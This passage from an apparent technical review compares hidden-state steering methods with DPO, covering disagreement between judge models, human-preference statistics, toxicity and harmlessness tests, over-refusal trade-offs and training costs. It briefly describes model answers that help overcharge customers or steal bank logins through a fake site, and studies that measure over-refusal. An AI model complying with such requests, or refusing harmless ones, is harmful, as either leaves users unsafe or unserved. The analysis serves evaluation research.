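| HH-RLHF, Vicuna | 85.1 / 82.9 | 89.0 / 85.6 | 81.2 / 74.6 | −5.591 / −5.288 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes3 | 86.8 / 85.7 | 78.7 / 84.3 | 75.8 / 73.6 | −4.297 / −4.268 |

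The two win-rate comparisons that DPO loses are SHP with Vicuna under the Llama judge and HH-RLHF with Hermes3 under the DeepSeek judge.

In the bottom row, DPO leads by 2.2 points when GPT-5.1 is the judge and by 1.1 when Llama is, but trails by 5.6 when DeepSeek judges the same two sets of answers. That deficit is more than three standard errors, so the sample of prompts doesn't explain it. The Llama and DeepSeek judges disagree even though the DeepSeek judge is built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

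Ashrafi and colleagues also ran other methods in that setting. Under the DeepSeek judge, RE-Control and Pref-CTRL score 84.0% and 84.3%, while DPO, conditional activation steering and best-of-N sampling (which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward) score between 78.7% and 79.9%. The Llama judge puts all five methods within 1.5 points of each other. So the DeepSeek judge seems to respond to some effect of value-network steering on the answers that the other two judges either don't detect or don't count in their scores. The paper doesn't identify that effect.

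Conclusions about Pref-CTRL's design also depend on the judge. On SHP with Vicuna, a version with only the new margin loss beats RE-Control by 5.4 points under the Llama judge but loses to it by 3.3 points under GPT-5.1.

Some of the disagreement may come from the judging prompt, which tells the judge to score each answer from 1 to 10 and consider "harmlessness, helpfulness, and level of detail". Asking for detail encourages the judge to prefer longer answers. When AlpacaEval's developers tested a similar scoring prompt from the makers of Vicuna, the judge picked the longer answer 74% of the time, compared with 68% with their own prompt. Ashrafi and colleagues tell the judge to ignore the order of the answers, but they don't describe swapping them or explain how they count ties. If ties don't count as wins, a judge that often gives equal scores will lower every method's win rate, which may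 partly explain why GPT-5.1's figures are so much lower on SHP.

GPT-5.1 is the only one of the three judges that scores DPO above Pref-CTRL in all four settings. Under GPT-5.1, DPO leads by an average of 4.0 points, with a standard error of about 1, and by 6.6 points on HH-RLHF with Vicuna. By that judge, Pref-CTRL does not match DPO within a 2-point margin. The results include no score for the unmodified models, so we can't tell whether Pref-CTRL keeps at least half of DPO's benefit. Pref-CTRL trails by an average of only 1.2 points under the Llama judge and by even less under DeepSeek, so a reader who trusts those judges could reasonably call the methods close.

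In the body of the paper, Ashrafi and colleagues write that their models performed close to DPO, and they mark the DPO rows in their table "for distant comparison only". They claim to match DPO only in the conclusion. Their discussion also mixes results from different versions of the method. The 86.7% they quote for Hermes3 on HH-RLHF under the Llama judge comes from the margin-only version, while the full method scored 85.7%.

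The split in the reward column, where DPO leads on SHP and Pref-CTRL on HH-RLHF, is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. The rewards come from UltraRM, which also supplied the training scores for Pref-CTRL's value network. Pref-CTRL therefore steers directly toward this measure, while DPO never used UltraRM. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, Pref-CTRL's reward is 0.30 higher than DPO's, yet DPO's win rate is higher under all three judges, by 2.2 to 6.6 points. RE-Control also has a higher reward than DPO there and a lower win rate under every judge.

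### What RAHF's volunteers preferred

Liu and colleagues also asked people, which the Pref-CTRL paper did not. Volunteers saw a prompt with two answers, labelled only A and B, and chose the more helpful, truthful and harmless one or called them similar. The comparisons with DPO came out as follows, in percent:

| | RAHF preferred | Similar | DPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF-SCIT | 41 | 38 | 21 |
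| RAHF-Dual | 35 | 43 | 22 |

Six volunteers each judged 100 dialogues, giving 600 verdicts. The two RAHF variants were each compared with HIR, PPO and DPO, making six comparisons. Each comparison therefore had 100 verdicts, probably one per dialogue, so each percentage point represents one verdict.

A sign test shows whether such a split could be luck. It leaves out the ties and asks how often a fair coin would produce a result at least this lopsided. For SCIT that means 41 or more heads, or 41 or more tails, in 62 tosses:

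$$p = 2\sum_{k=41}^{62}\binom{62}{k}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^{62} \approx 0.015$$

For Dual, with 35 of 57, $p$ is about 0.11, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. SCIT's advantage is significant at that level, even after correcting for running two tests.

Counting a tie as half a win is more useful for judging whether the methods match. SCIT then scores 60% against DPO, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 68%, and Dual scores 56.5%, with an interval of 49% to 64%. If the verdicts are representative, these results rule out all but a tiny deficit for either variant against this DPO model. The comparison with DPO is also direct, which is not the case in AlpacaEval or MT-Bench.

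The volunteers' judgments also agree closely with AlpacaEval. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the AlpacaEval win rates imply that SCIT would win 57.6% of direct contests with DPO and Dual 56.6%, while the volunteers' figures are 60% and 56.5%. With only 100 dialogues, such close agreement is partly luck, but it makes RAHF's AlpacaEval lead less likely to be merely a quirk of GPT-4's judging. This is the main support the human evidence gives RAHF, and it counts for more than the MT-Bench averages, which are too imprecise to contradict it.

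Liu and colleagues don't say how they divided the six comparisons among the six volunteers, so it is unclear how far the verdicts represent people in general. Each volunteer may have judged one whole comparison. If so, the 41-to-21 result reflects one person's taste, and the sign test shows only that this person's preference wasn't random. If the volunteers shared out each comparison, the result represents up to six people. Because each dialogue received only one verdict, the data also can't show how often two volunteers would have agreed.

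Human raters, like model judges, tend to pick longer answers. AlpacaEval's human raters picked the clearly longer answer 64% of the time, only slightly less often than GPT-4. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which reanalysed the MT-Bench verdicts, found that answer length correlated with winning for both human experts and GPT-4. Stronger models write more, which must explain some of this correlation, but length could still have contributed to RAHF's lead among the volunteers.

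A preferred answer can also be wrong. AlpacaEval's developers noticed that their human raters often rewarded style over factual accuracy, and a sample in the RAHF paper shows how easily that can happen. Asked for a table of the planets and their dimensions, RAHF-Dual gave Mercury's mass as about 302.6 million kilograms; it is actually 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. RAHF-SCIT got Mercury right but gave Mars a diameter of 6,371 km, which is the Earth's radius, and listed distances in kilometres under a heading for astronomical units. Liu and colleagues present both tables as better than the rival methods' answers and credit them with "accurate, quantitative information".

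## What the harmlessness tests covered

The volunteers who compared RAHF with DPO had to pick the "more helpful, truthful, and harmless" answer. RAHF's lead with them could come from any mixture of the three qualities, including one in which its answers were less safe. Premise P3 therefore requires researchers to measure harmlessness separately. Even then, the word can refer to at least four abilities:

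- recognising harmful text, such as labelling a sentence about an ethnic group as hateful
- declining harmful requests, such as a request for help with stealing a colleague's password
- answering harmless requests that only sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen program (researchers call a failure here over-refusal)
- keeping all this up when a user rephrases, insists or talks to the model for a long time

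A model can easily have one of these abilities and lack another. A model that refuses every request will refuse all the harmful ones, but it is useless. A model can also label an insult correctly and still write one when asked.

| Method | Test that bears on harmlessness | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| RAHF | ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset | Recognising harmful text |
| RAHF | Volunteers' choices | Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness together |
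| RE-Control, Pref-CTRL | Judges' scores on HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness and detail together |
| Pref-CTRL | Judges' scores on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset covering 19 categories of harm | The same mixture |
| PaLRS | None (mathematics and code) | – |
| CAST | None (summaries, film reviews, questions about a passage) | – |

### RAHF on ToxiGen

RAHF's only separate safety result is in an appendix. Liu and colleagues gave each model sentences from ToxiGen, some implicitly hateful and some benign, and measured how often it told them apart.

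| Method | ToxiGen accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| HIR | 43.09 |
| PPO | 48.62 |
| SFT | 49.89 |
| RAHF-Dual | 50.85 |
| DPO | 59.26 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 67.45 |

Random guessing would score about 50%, and PPO, SFT and RAHF-Dual are all within 1.4 points of that. All six figures correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 940, so the test probably had 940 sentences, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points. Only DPO and RAHF-SCIT clearly beat guessing. RAHF-SCIT leads DPO by 8.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.9 to 12.5, and RAHF-Dual trails DPO by almost the same amount. The two RAHF variants were half a point apart on AlpacaEval, so GPT-4's judgments there did not reflect the gap between them on this test.

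Liu and colleagues conclude that their method "not only did not harm the model's safety" but, in the SCIT version, made the model better at identifying harmful statements. The claim about identifying harmful statements is fair. Showing that the method did not harm safety would require a score for the starting model, which the table lacks, and a test of behaviour. As used here, ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises harmful statements, not what it writes when someone asks for something harmful. SCIT's high score could plausibly come from its contrastive training, which already rewards a helper model for telling good answers from bad. That skill could carry over to labelling hateful sentences, regardless of how the final model handles a harmful request.

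### One score for three qualities

HH-RLHF contains harmful requests, so RE-Control and Pref-CTRL were tested on some. But the judging prompt, which Ashrafi and colleagues took from RE-Control, combines harmlessness, helpfulness and detail into a single score, which doesn't measure harmlessness separately.

One of the paper's sample dialogues shows how this can go wrong. A mechanic asks for more ways to overcharge customers. RE-Control's answer lists several tricks, while Pref-CTRL's answer refuses and suggests honest ways to earn more. Suppose a judge scores each answer for harmlessness, helpfulness and detail, then averages the scores. The refusal might get 10, 6 and 4, an average of 6.7. The list of tricks might get 3, 9 and 9, an average of 7, and be rated the better answer.

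A win rate averaged over a whole test set can also hide poor performance on harmful requests. Suppose 150 of 1,000 prompts are harmful requests, and one method wins on 80% of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. A second method writes longer answers and wins on 88% of the harmless prompts, but on only 40% of the harmful ones because it complies with many of them. Its overall win rate is 80.8%, slightly higher than the first method's, even though its win rate on harmful requests is half as high.

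Another problem is that the reference answer may itself be unsafe. It is the answer people preferred in the dataset, but it was only the better of two, and in several of the printed dialogues the assistant has already gone along with the harmful request in an earlier turn.

The printed examples favour Pref-CTRL, which refuses outright in two of them where RE-Control helps. But Ashrafi and colleagues chose the examples, and none includes DPO's answer. They already had all the answers, so they could have counted each method's refusals just by running the judge again with a different question.

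They also ran a transfer test, in which they took value networks trained on SHP or HH-RLHF and used them on PKU-SafeRLHF without retraining.

| Value network trained on | Judge | RE-Control (%) | Pref-CTRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Llama | 81 | 83 |
| SHP | DeepSeek | 73 | 75 |
| HH-RLHF | Llama | 78 | 80 |
| HH-RLHF | DeepSeek | 65 | 67 |

Pref-CTRL leads by exactly 2 points every time. The paper describes samples of 1,000 prompts per dataset, but it reports eight whole-number percentages in a row, which would be very unlikely with 1,000 prompts and suggests that this test used about 100. (The same experiment on Nectar, a general dataset, gave figures such as 30.67%, which is possible with 300 prompts but not with 1,000.) If this test did use about 100 prompts, each lead amounts to about two prompts, with a standard error of 5 to 7 points.

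A larger sample would do little to show whether Pref-CTRL matches DPO on safety, because the test includes neither DPO nor the unmodified model. The judges also used the same combined score as before. The networks trained on SHP's ordinary Reddit questions did slightly better than those trained on HH-RLHF, which is partly meant to teach harmlessness. That would be surprising if the scores mainly reflected safety, though 100 prompts are too few to be sure.

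*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, related to RE-Control but built for safety, with much the same gap in its evidence. The method corrects the model's internal state at each token, as RE-Control does, but first removes the part of the correction that lies along the main directions of the hidden states for harmless prompts. The paper compares it with RE-Control and other test-time methods, but not with RLHF or DPO. It reports a reward model's score and a 1-to-10 quality rating that combines helpfulness, accuracy, fluency and safety. It also uses ToxiGen, but scores the model's responses to it, so the results aren't comparable with RAHF's.

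Dang and colleagues' most striking figure is a 229% rise in average reward on ToxiGen, from about 0.17 to 0.55. This percentage means very little because only differences between rewards matter. Adding 5 to every score wouldn't change any preference, but it would turn the same improvement into a 7% rise. On some harmless datasets, the quality rating fell slightly below the unmodified model's, which they attribute to "stringent safety filtering". That sounds a lot like over-refusal when the prompts are harmless, but they don't report refusal rates that would settle it.

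### Toxicity: ProFS against DPO

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, did compare DPO with a method based on hidden states on a measure of harm. Their method, ProFS (projection filter for subspaces), finds the directions in which toxic and non-toxic sentences differ and removes them from the weights. Write $X^+$ for a matrix whose rows are the hidden states of toxic sentences at one layer, and $X^-$ for their non-toxic counterparts. The first step subtracts the two and removes the component along $\mu$, the average non-toxic state:

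$$T = (X^+ - X^-)\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\|\mu\|^2}\right)$$

A singular value decomposition of $T$ then gives the directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ that account for most of the remaining difference. In GPT-2 the top two correspond mostly to swear words and insults. The last step projects these directions out of certain weight matrices $W$ in the middle and upper layers:

$$W_{\text{edited}} = \Big(I - \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^\top\Big) W$$

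Like RAHF, the method reads hidden states and ends with an ordinary model whose weights have changed.

The test used the "challenge" part of RealToxicityPrompts, about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. A classifier, Detoxify, scored what the models wrote. Perplexity, measured on Wikipedia text, shows how well the model still predicts normal writing, and lower is better. These are the results for GPT-2 medium, averaged over three samples of training pairs:

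| Training pairs | DPO: toxicity (%) | DPO: perplexity | ProFS: toxicity (%) | ProFS: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00 | 29.70 | 48.00 | 29.70 |
| 50 | 47.38 | 29.75 | 30.64 | 31.37 |
| 100 | 46.12 | 29.69 | 28.62 | 32.37 |
| 500 | 37.61 | 29.78 | 26.83 | 32.50 |
| 1,000 | 37.61 | 29.78 | 26.62 | 32.26 |

ProFS leaves toxicity far lower than DPO does when data is scarce, and still about 11 points lower with 1,000 pairs. Doubling DPO's data again, to 2,000 pairs, reduced its toxicity only to 36.36%. On four larger models with six to seven billion weights, Uppaal and colleagues found that ProFS with 500 pairs was almost always more effective than DPO with 2,000.

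This is the best evidence here for a hidden-state method on a harm-related measure, but it isn't quite a like-for-like comparison. ProFS raised perplexity by about 9%, and DPO hardly changed it. DPO ran with default settings and β at 0.1, and a smaller β might have lowered toxicity further at a similar cost in perplexity. (When a larger model judged the fluency of the generated text itself, the two methods were almost level, at 19.03 for ProFS and 18.97 for DPO, so ProFS's extra cost may be small in practice.)

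A model can also get a good toxicity score because it is broken. In one experiment, Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects $\mu$. Toxicity fell to 9.91%, by far the lowest for any version of ProFS, because the model wrote gibberish.

Larger models kept most of their abilities. The paper gives Mistral-7B's average over seven reasoning and knowledge tests as 65.32% after DPO and 63.59% after ProFS, but the individual scores average 64.55% and 63.18%. Compared with the unedited model's 64.23%, these recalculated averages are about a point lower after ProFS and no lower after DPO.

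ProFS is also robust to mislabelled data. With the labels swapped on half the pairs, DPO's toxicity rose to 51.40%, worse than no training, while ProFS's stayed at 28.15%. Swapping a pair only flips the sign of one row of $T$, which leaves $T^\top T$, and therefore the directions $v_i$, unchanged. This is useful when labels are noisy, but it also means that the method barely uses the labels. It removes the main axis along which the two sets differ, regardless of which end people prefer.

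None of this tests refusal, since a model that completes a sentence without swearing has not declined anything. Uppaal and colleagues tested somewhat broader preferences with HH-Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with preferred answers from GPT-4. After training on 500 pairs, ProFS beat the unedited Mistral-7B on 78.2% of prompts and DPO beat it on 74.1%, with GPT-4o mini as judge. The judging prompt again combines harmlessness, helpfulness and detail. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they compared ProFS only with the unedited model, and ProFS's win rate ranged from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity.

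One of the paper's examples shows why such a win rate can't be used to measure refusals. A user wants to steal colleagues' bank logins with a fake website. The edited model's answer starts with a statement that this can't be done, then adds "you can certainly try, and you'll probably succeed". The judge preferred this to the unedited model's answer, which explained that encryption would make the plan fail.

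### What steering does to refusal and usefulness

A push on the hidden states affects everything the later layers compute, so it can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, worked out how quickly the gain and the damage should grow. They measure alignment as $B$, the probability of an acceptable answer minus the probability of an unacceptable one, and helpfulness as $P$, the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly. For a steering vector of size $r$, their two results have the form

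$$B(r) \ge \tanh\big(a r + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\big), \qquad P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,k\,(1 + c\,r^2)}$$

where $B_0$ and $P_0$ are the values without steering and $a$, $k$ and $c$ are positive constants that depend on the model and the question. For small $r$, alignment rises in proportion to $r$ while helpfulness falls with $r^2$. Take $B_0 = -0.5$, $P_0 = 0.8$, $a = k = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, values chosen only for illustration. Raising $r$ from 0 to 2 lifts the guaranteed alignment from −0.5 to 0.90 and lowers the ceiling on correct answers from 80% to 74%. Going on to 4 adds only 0.10 to alignment, and the ceiling drops to 61%.

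In Liu and colleagues' appendix, raising the strength α from 1 to 5 to 10 increased the TruthfulQA score of one RAHF variant, RAHF-Dual, from 49.2% to 52.1% to 53.3%, but lowered its score on GSM8K's mathematics problems from 16.4% to 15.2% to 9.3%. Another variant, RAHF-SCIT, stayed between 16.6% and 17.7% on GSM8K throughout, so raising α doesn't always lower the mathematics score.

Wolf and colleagues' theory assumes that the vector's effect on unrelated answers is random noise, which is probably false for refusals. The model may represent a harmless question about killing a frozen program much as it represents a harmful request. If so, a vector that promotes refusing would cause errors in a consistent direction on such questions.

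In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) added a plain refusal vector, computed by the usual averaging of hidden states, to two instruction-tuned models. They counted harmful compliance on 320 malicious requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and full compliance on 318 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful requests: complies (%) | Harmless requests: fully complies (%) |
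|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.50 | 56.29 |
| with refusal vector | 14.06 | 38.36 |
| with OPIUM | 27.50 | 61.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.31 | 43.71 |
| with refusal vector | 15.31 | 38.99 |
| with OPIUM | 20.31 | 41.01 |

On Qwen, the refusal vector cut harmful compliance by more than half, but it also cut full compliance with harmless requests by 18 points. A paper that reported only harmful compliance would show a large safety gain without this side effect.

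The proposed remedy, OPIUM, adjusts the vector so that the model behaves like the steered version on harmful prompts and like the unsteered one on harmless prompts. It restored the lost helpfulness on Qwen and about half of it on Llama, but gave up much of the safety gain, keeping 5 of 18 points on Qwen and 5 of 10 on Llama. Qwen still ended up both safer and more helpful than it was at the start, so OPIUM did more than trade one for the other.

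Over-refusal depends on steering strength. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports refusal rates for several steering directions at a range of strengths. As strength increases, the model refuses more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. Some directions are more selective than others at moderate strengths, but all are about equally selective at high strengths. Testing at only one strength can therefore make a selective vector look no better than the others.

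Steering that doesn't target refusal can still weaken it. In Aravindan and colleagues' tests on Qwen, a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) raised compliance with harmful requests from 28.7% to 45.0%, even though corrigibility is itself a safety goal. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, describes another case in which steering a model towards happiness made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

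Training the shift into the weights, as RAHF does, might avoid this, but there is little evidence either way. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026) examines a technique that adds vectors for traits such as sycophancy during fine-tuning. Earlier work recommended the technique because it preserves more of the model's abilities, but did not check its effect on refusals. The paper measures that effect with three safety benchmarks, and its literature review found no earlier study that had done so directly.

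These studies mostly compare a steered model with the same model unsteered, so they can't show that steering is worse than DPO. Preference training also has side effects. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences before release, and the unsteered model refused 43% of the harmless requests outright. Wehner and colleagues counted papers that compare representation engineering with fine-tuning. The hidden-state method controlled the target behaviour better in 18 papers and worse in 5, and it preserved general abilities better in 8 and worse in 1. They warn that most of these comparisons come from papers proposing the new methods, which biases the count. The count also doesn't cover how well the methods preserved refusals, as distinct from general abilities.

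### What a fair comparison would include

A harmlessness comparison should at least report how often each model, including the unmodified one, helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, using the same prompts for every model. A judge model can measure both rates if its instructions ask only whether the answer helped or refused, and people should check a sample of its judgments.

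Both methods should start from the same model and use the same preference pairs, which need to include harmful requests. A DPO model trained only on mathematics problems would be a weak safety baseline.

Each method should also be tested at several settings, because changing DPO's β or the strength of a steering vector can reduce harmful answers while increasing unnecessary refusals, or the reverse. As with reward and KL, researchers should therefore compare whole curves of the two error rates. If a paper reports only one setting for each method, the method with fewer harmful answers and more unnecessary refusals may just be set more cautiously.

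Both methods need separate tests on adversarial prompts and long conversations. Wehner and colleagues found little evidence that representation engineering can control long answers or multi-turn conversations, and cite early signs that vectors derived from short answers steer long ones poorly. Ashrafi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments focus on single-turn prompts. Wolf and colleagues point out that adversarial prompts can still draw harmful output from models trained with RLHF, so RLHF is also an imperfect standard for comparison.

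The number of prompts limits how small a rise in harmful answers a test can rule out. If DPO and a hidden-state method both comply with 15% of harmful requests, a test that uses 320 prompts, the size of the HarmBench set above, and treats the two sets of answers as independent has an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of about 8 percentage points, or about 50% more harmful answers. The same chance of ruling out a 5-point rise takes about 800 prompts, and a 2-point rise takes about 5,000.

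## How much smaller and cheaper the hidden-state methods are

A hidden-state method that falls slightly short of DPO could still be the better choice if it costs much less. The papers give several reasons to expect low costs. CAST can run on as few as 256 trained numbers, PaLRS needs only 100 preference pairs, and RE-Control leaves the model's weights alone. But these are savings on different things, and premise P4 requires the bill for each method to cover the same items. There are at least five:

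- trainable parameters
- preference data
- training compute, including the training of any helper models
- the search for good settings
- extra compute for each token the finished model writes

| | Numbers trained | Preference data | Training | Search | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, as run for the Pref-CTRL paper | About 4.2 million (estimate) | 160,000 pairs | 10,000 updates | None reported | None after merging |
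| RAHF-Dual | Probably two whole 7B models, then an adapter | Two of the three parts of UltraFeedback | Two SFT runs, then 2,500 updates | Three strengths, three layer ranges | None after merging |
| Pref-CTRL | 33.6 million | HH-RLHF or SHP, plus a reward model | 50 epochs for the value network | Step size and number of steps | 100 gradient steps |
| CAST, summaries with GPT-J | 32,768, half of them discarded | 8,192 pairs | 16 separate runs | Scan of 128 heads, test of 16, six strengths | Almost none |
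| PaLRS, Llama 8B | None (the vector has 4,096 numbers) | 100 pairs | None | Which 100 pairs to use, and strength | One addition |

### An edit at every token is a change of weights

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that CAST has 256 to 16,384 parameters. The count is accurate, but for several of these methods, a line of algebra shows that editing states is equivalent to training weights, so the count suggests a larger difference than there is.

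An attention head in Llama-3-8B produces a vector $h$ of 128 numbers for each token. The model multiplies $h$ by a fixed matrix $P$, the head's share of the layer's output weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. CAST's low-rank version changes $h$ just before this multiplication, by adding $aBAh$. The matrix $A$ reduces $h$ to four numbers, $B$ expands them to 128 again, and $a$ combines the strength setting with a fixed scaling factor. If the edit applies at every token, then

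$$P(h + aBAh) = (P + aPBA)\,h$$

The right-hand side describes an unedited head with different output weights. Suppose a head has two outputs, 3 and 1, and $P$ weights them by 1 and 2, so the head writes 3 + 2 = 5. If an edit doubles the first output, the head writes 6 + 2 = 8. Changing the weights to 2 and 2 instead also gives 8, and the two changes give the same result for any other pair of outputs.

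The added matrix $aPBA$ has rank at most four, so CAST's edit is a LoRA update. Unlike ordinary LoRA, which learns its output directions freely, CAST can use only directions that $P$ already provides. Anyone could merge the edit into the weights and distribute the result as a normal model.

The constant-vector version of CAST is simpler still. Since $P(h + av) = Ph + aPv$, it adds the same term, $aPv$, at every token, which makes that term a bias, an ordinary neural network parameter. GPT-2 models already have a bias at this point in every layer, so fine-tuning existing weights could do anything the 256-number controller for film reviews does. The steering vectors of PaLRS and BiPO also act as biases, because adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at every token is equivalent to adding a bias to the output of the layer below.

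Some hidden-state edits can't be replaced by a fixed change to the model's weights. CAST's prompt-only version treats prompt tokens and answer tokens differently, which a single set of weights can't do, although a user could get the same effect by switching off a LoRA adapter once the model has processed the prompt. RE-Control computes its correction from the gradient of a nonlinear network, so no fixed matrix can reproduce it.

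The equivalence also shows why parameter counts mislead. The count depends on how the change is written, even when the resulting model is the same. For eight heads of Llama-3-8B, $A$ and $B$ together contain 8,192 numbers. Multiplying out $PB$, as LoRA would, raises the count to 135,168, and writing out the changed weights in full raises it to 4.2 million.

Training fewer numbers also saves little memory or computation during training. With Adam, the usual optimiser, each trained number takes up roughly 16 bytes, which hold the number itself, its gradient and some running averages. An adapter with 4.2 million numbers therefore needs about 67 MB, and CAST's 16,384 need about a quarter of a megabyte, but the frozen 7B model takes up 14 GB in both cases. The amount of computation is similar too, because every update has to run text forward through the whole model and then carry gradients back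 to the edited layer.

### DPO with an equally small adapter

CAST's loss has the same form as DPO's, and on the summarisation task it uses length-normalised scores. On that task, CAST with every-token control is therefore almost the same as length-normalised DPO on a tiny, restricted LoRA adapter. The only differences are that CAST adds a small penalty on the size of the edit and that Zhang and colleagues trained the heads one at a time.

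On this reading, CAST's comparison on summaries sets a small DPO-like run against larger DPO runs that other people did with other data, so it can't show whether editing hidden states has any advantage over training weights. A fair test would compare CAST with DPO on the same 8,192 pairs, using an adapter of the same size, placed on the same eight heads in one version and elsewhere in another. If the first version matched CAST, as the algebra predicts, the benefit would come from small adapters in general. If the second also matched it, the search for the right heads would add nothing.

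One reason to expect small adapters to do well is that preference labels contain little information. A label marking which of two answers people preferred carries at most one bit, so the 8,192 labels for the summarisation task carry at most 8,192 bits, or one kilobyte. CAST's controller for LION has 8,192 numbers of 32 bits each, which is more than enough to store the labels. But training also draws on the text of the answers, and a small adapter in the wrong part of the model may be unable to produce the preferred behaviour.

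BiPO, tested in the same paper, uses a loss modelled on DPO's to learn a steering vector equivalent to a single bias vector of 4,096 numbers. On summaries, it achieved 42% of DPO's gain over SFT with GPT-J and 50% with LION, compared with 98% and 58% for CAST's low-rank edit at every token. On ConFiQA, where the model gives a short answer from a passage, BiPO came within 7 points of DPO on answer occurrence with Llama-3-8B and beat it by 5.6 points with Qwen2-7B. A single bias vector may be enough to change which source a model answers from, but it seems too little for choosing and compressing the content of a whole post.

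Placement also matters for adapters this small. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing eight heads. With Llama-3-8B on ConFiQA, three random choices reached 62% to 66% answer occurrence, and the heads from CAST's own scan reached 79%. Another method reached 86% by picking the heads whose states best allow a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and it doesn't require switching off components one by one. CAST's scan came first with Qwen2.5-14B on ConFiQA and with both models on summaries. The ConFiQA comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement, because CAST trained its heads in two groups of four and the other methods trained all eight together. An adapter that covers every layer probably depends less on placement, which is a practical reason to accept a few million parameters.

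### Whether preference training moves hidden states in few directions

A tiny edit could match DPO most easily if DPO shifted hidden states along only a few directions. The papers on hidden-state methods offer only indirect evidence on whether it does.

Liu and colleagues plotted the last token's hidden state at layer 22 for their starting model, their two helper models and the finished RAHF-Dual model. They interpreted the plot as showing a "good direction" and a "bad direction", with RAHF moving further along the good one. The plot uses t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. t-SNE does not preserve directions or long distances, so the plot can't show that the shift is a single direction in the original space. None of the plotted models was trained with DPO.

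La Cava and Tagarelli compared the hidden states for the chosen and rejected answers in 100 mathematics pairs. In the middle and late layers, the two states in many pairs were far apart and pointed in different directions, as measured by low cosine similarity. From this they conclude that the differences are mostly consistent in direction, so one averaged vector can serve for all pairs. Low similarity within a pair doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows only that the two answers have different states, and the difference could still point in a different direction for each pair. Testing the conclusion requires measuring the similarity between the differences of separate pairs.

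CAST's scan compares models before and after DPO, though it measures effects on the answer instead of directions. Zhang and colleagues switched off each of Llama-3-8B's 32 attention layers in turn on 300 ConFiQA questions and measured how much the model's preference for the desired answer changed. A layer's effect on a given question differed by an average of 1.00 before and after DPO, measured as a gap between token scores before they are converted to probabilities. The average effect changed sign in eight layers, and 11 layers still reduced the preference for the desired answer on average after DPO. DPO therefore affects much of the network, but the underlying change could still be simple, because shifting the hidden state in one direction at an early layer would alter what every later layer computes.

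A more direct test would run the SFT and DPO models on the same text, subtract their hidden states, and count how many directions account for most of the difference. If a few directions were enough at some layer, a small edit there would have a good chance of reproducing DPO's effect. If it took hundreds, a method that matched DPO on one benchmark would more likely have done so because the benchmark covers only a small part of what DPO changes.

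### RAHF: the helper models

RAHF produces a rank-8 LoRA adapter, half the rank of the adapter in the paper's DPO run. It uses compute mainly in training. RAHF-Dual first fine-tunes two helper models, each a copy of the 7B model, then trains the adapter for 2,500 updates of eight examples each. The paper's DPO run also trains an adapter, but it needs only one of those helpers, which it uses as its reference model.

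Liu and colleagues call RAHF computationally efficient but report no training times. We can estimate the compute roughly by taking one unit to be the arithmetic of running the model once over a prompt and an answer. Training all the weights takes about 3 units per answer, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. LoRA takes about 2, because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. The helpers were probably trained in full. Liu and colleagues don't say so outright, but the helpers' settings list no LoRA rank and use the same learning rate as the full fine-tuning of the starting model. The figures below are in units per preference pair and assume that the three parts of UltraFeedback are equal, with about 20,000 pairs each.

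| Stage | RAHF-Dual | RAHF-SCIT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning whole models | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| Training the adapter | Up to 5 | Up to 2 | 18 |
| Total | Up to 17 | Up to 26 | 24 |

RAHF-SCIT has only one helper model, but its loss formula requires scoring both answers under both instructions, which takes four passes per pair in each epoch. DPO's adapter takes a lot of compute to train because Liu and colleagues trained it for three epochs, running both answers through both the policy and the reference model in each epoch.

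By this count, RAHF-Dual needed about 30% less arithmetic than DPO, and RAHF-SCIT slightly more. With a single epoch, DPO's total would fall to 12, the least of the three. RAHF's advantage over DPO is therefore small and depends on how long DPO is trained. Its advantage over PPO is probably larger, since PPO also needs a reward model, a critic and newly generated answers.

DPO needs less memory than RAHF-Dual. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, fine-tuning a whole 7B model takes about 110 GB before counting intermediate results, while LoRA takes little more than the 14 GB for the model itself. A developer who already has an SFT model could run DPO on a single large GPU, but RAHF-Dual would still require fine-tuning a second whole model on the rejected answers. All three methods produce an adapter that can be merged into the model's weights, so none of them slows the model down afterwards.

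### RE-Control and Pref-CTRL: paying for every token

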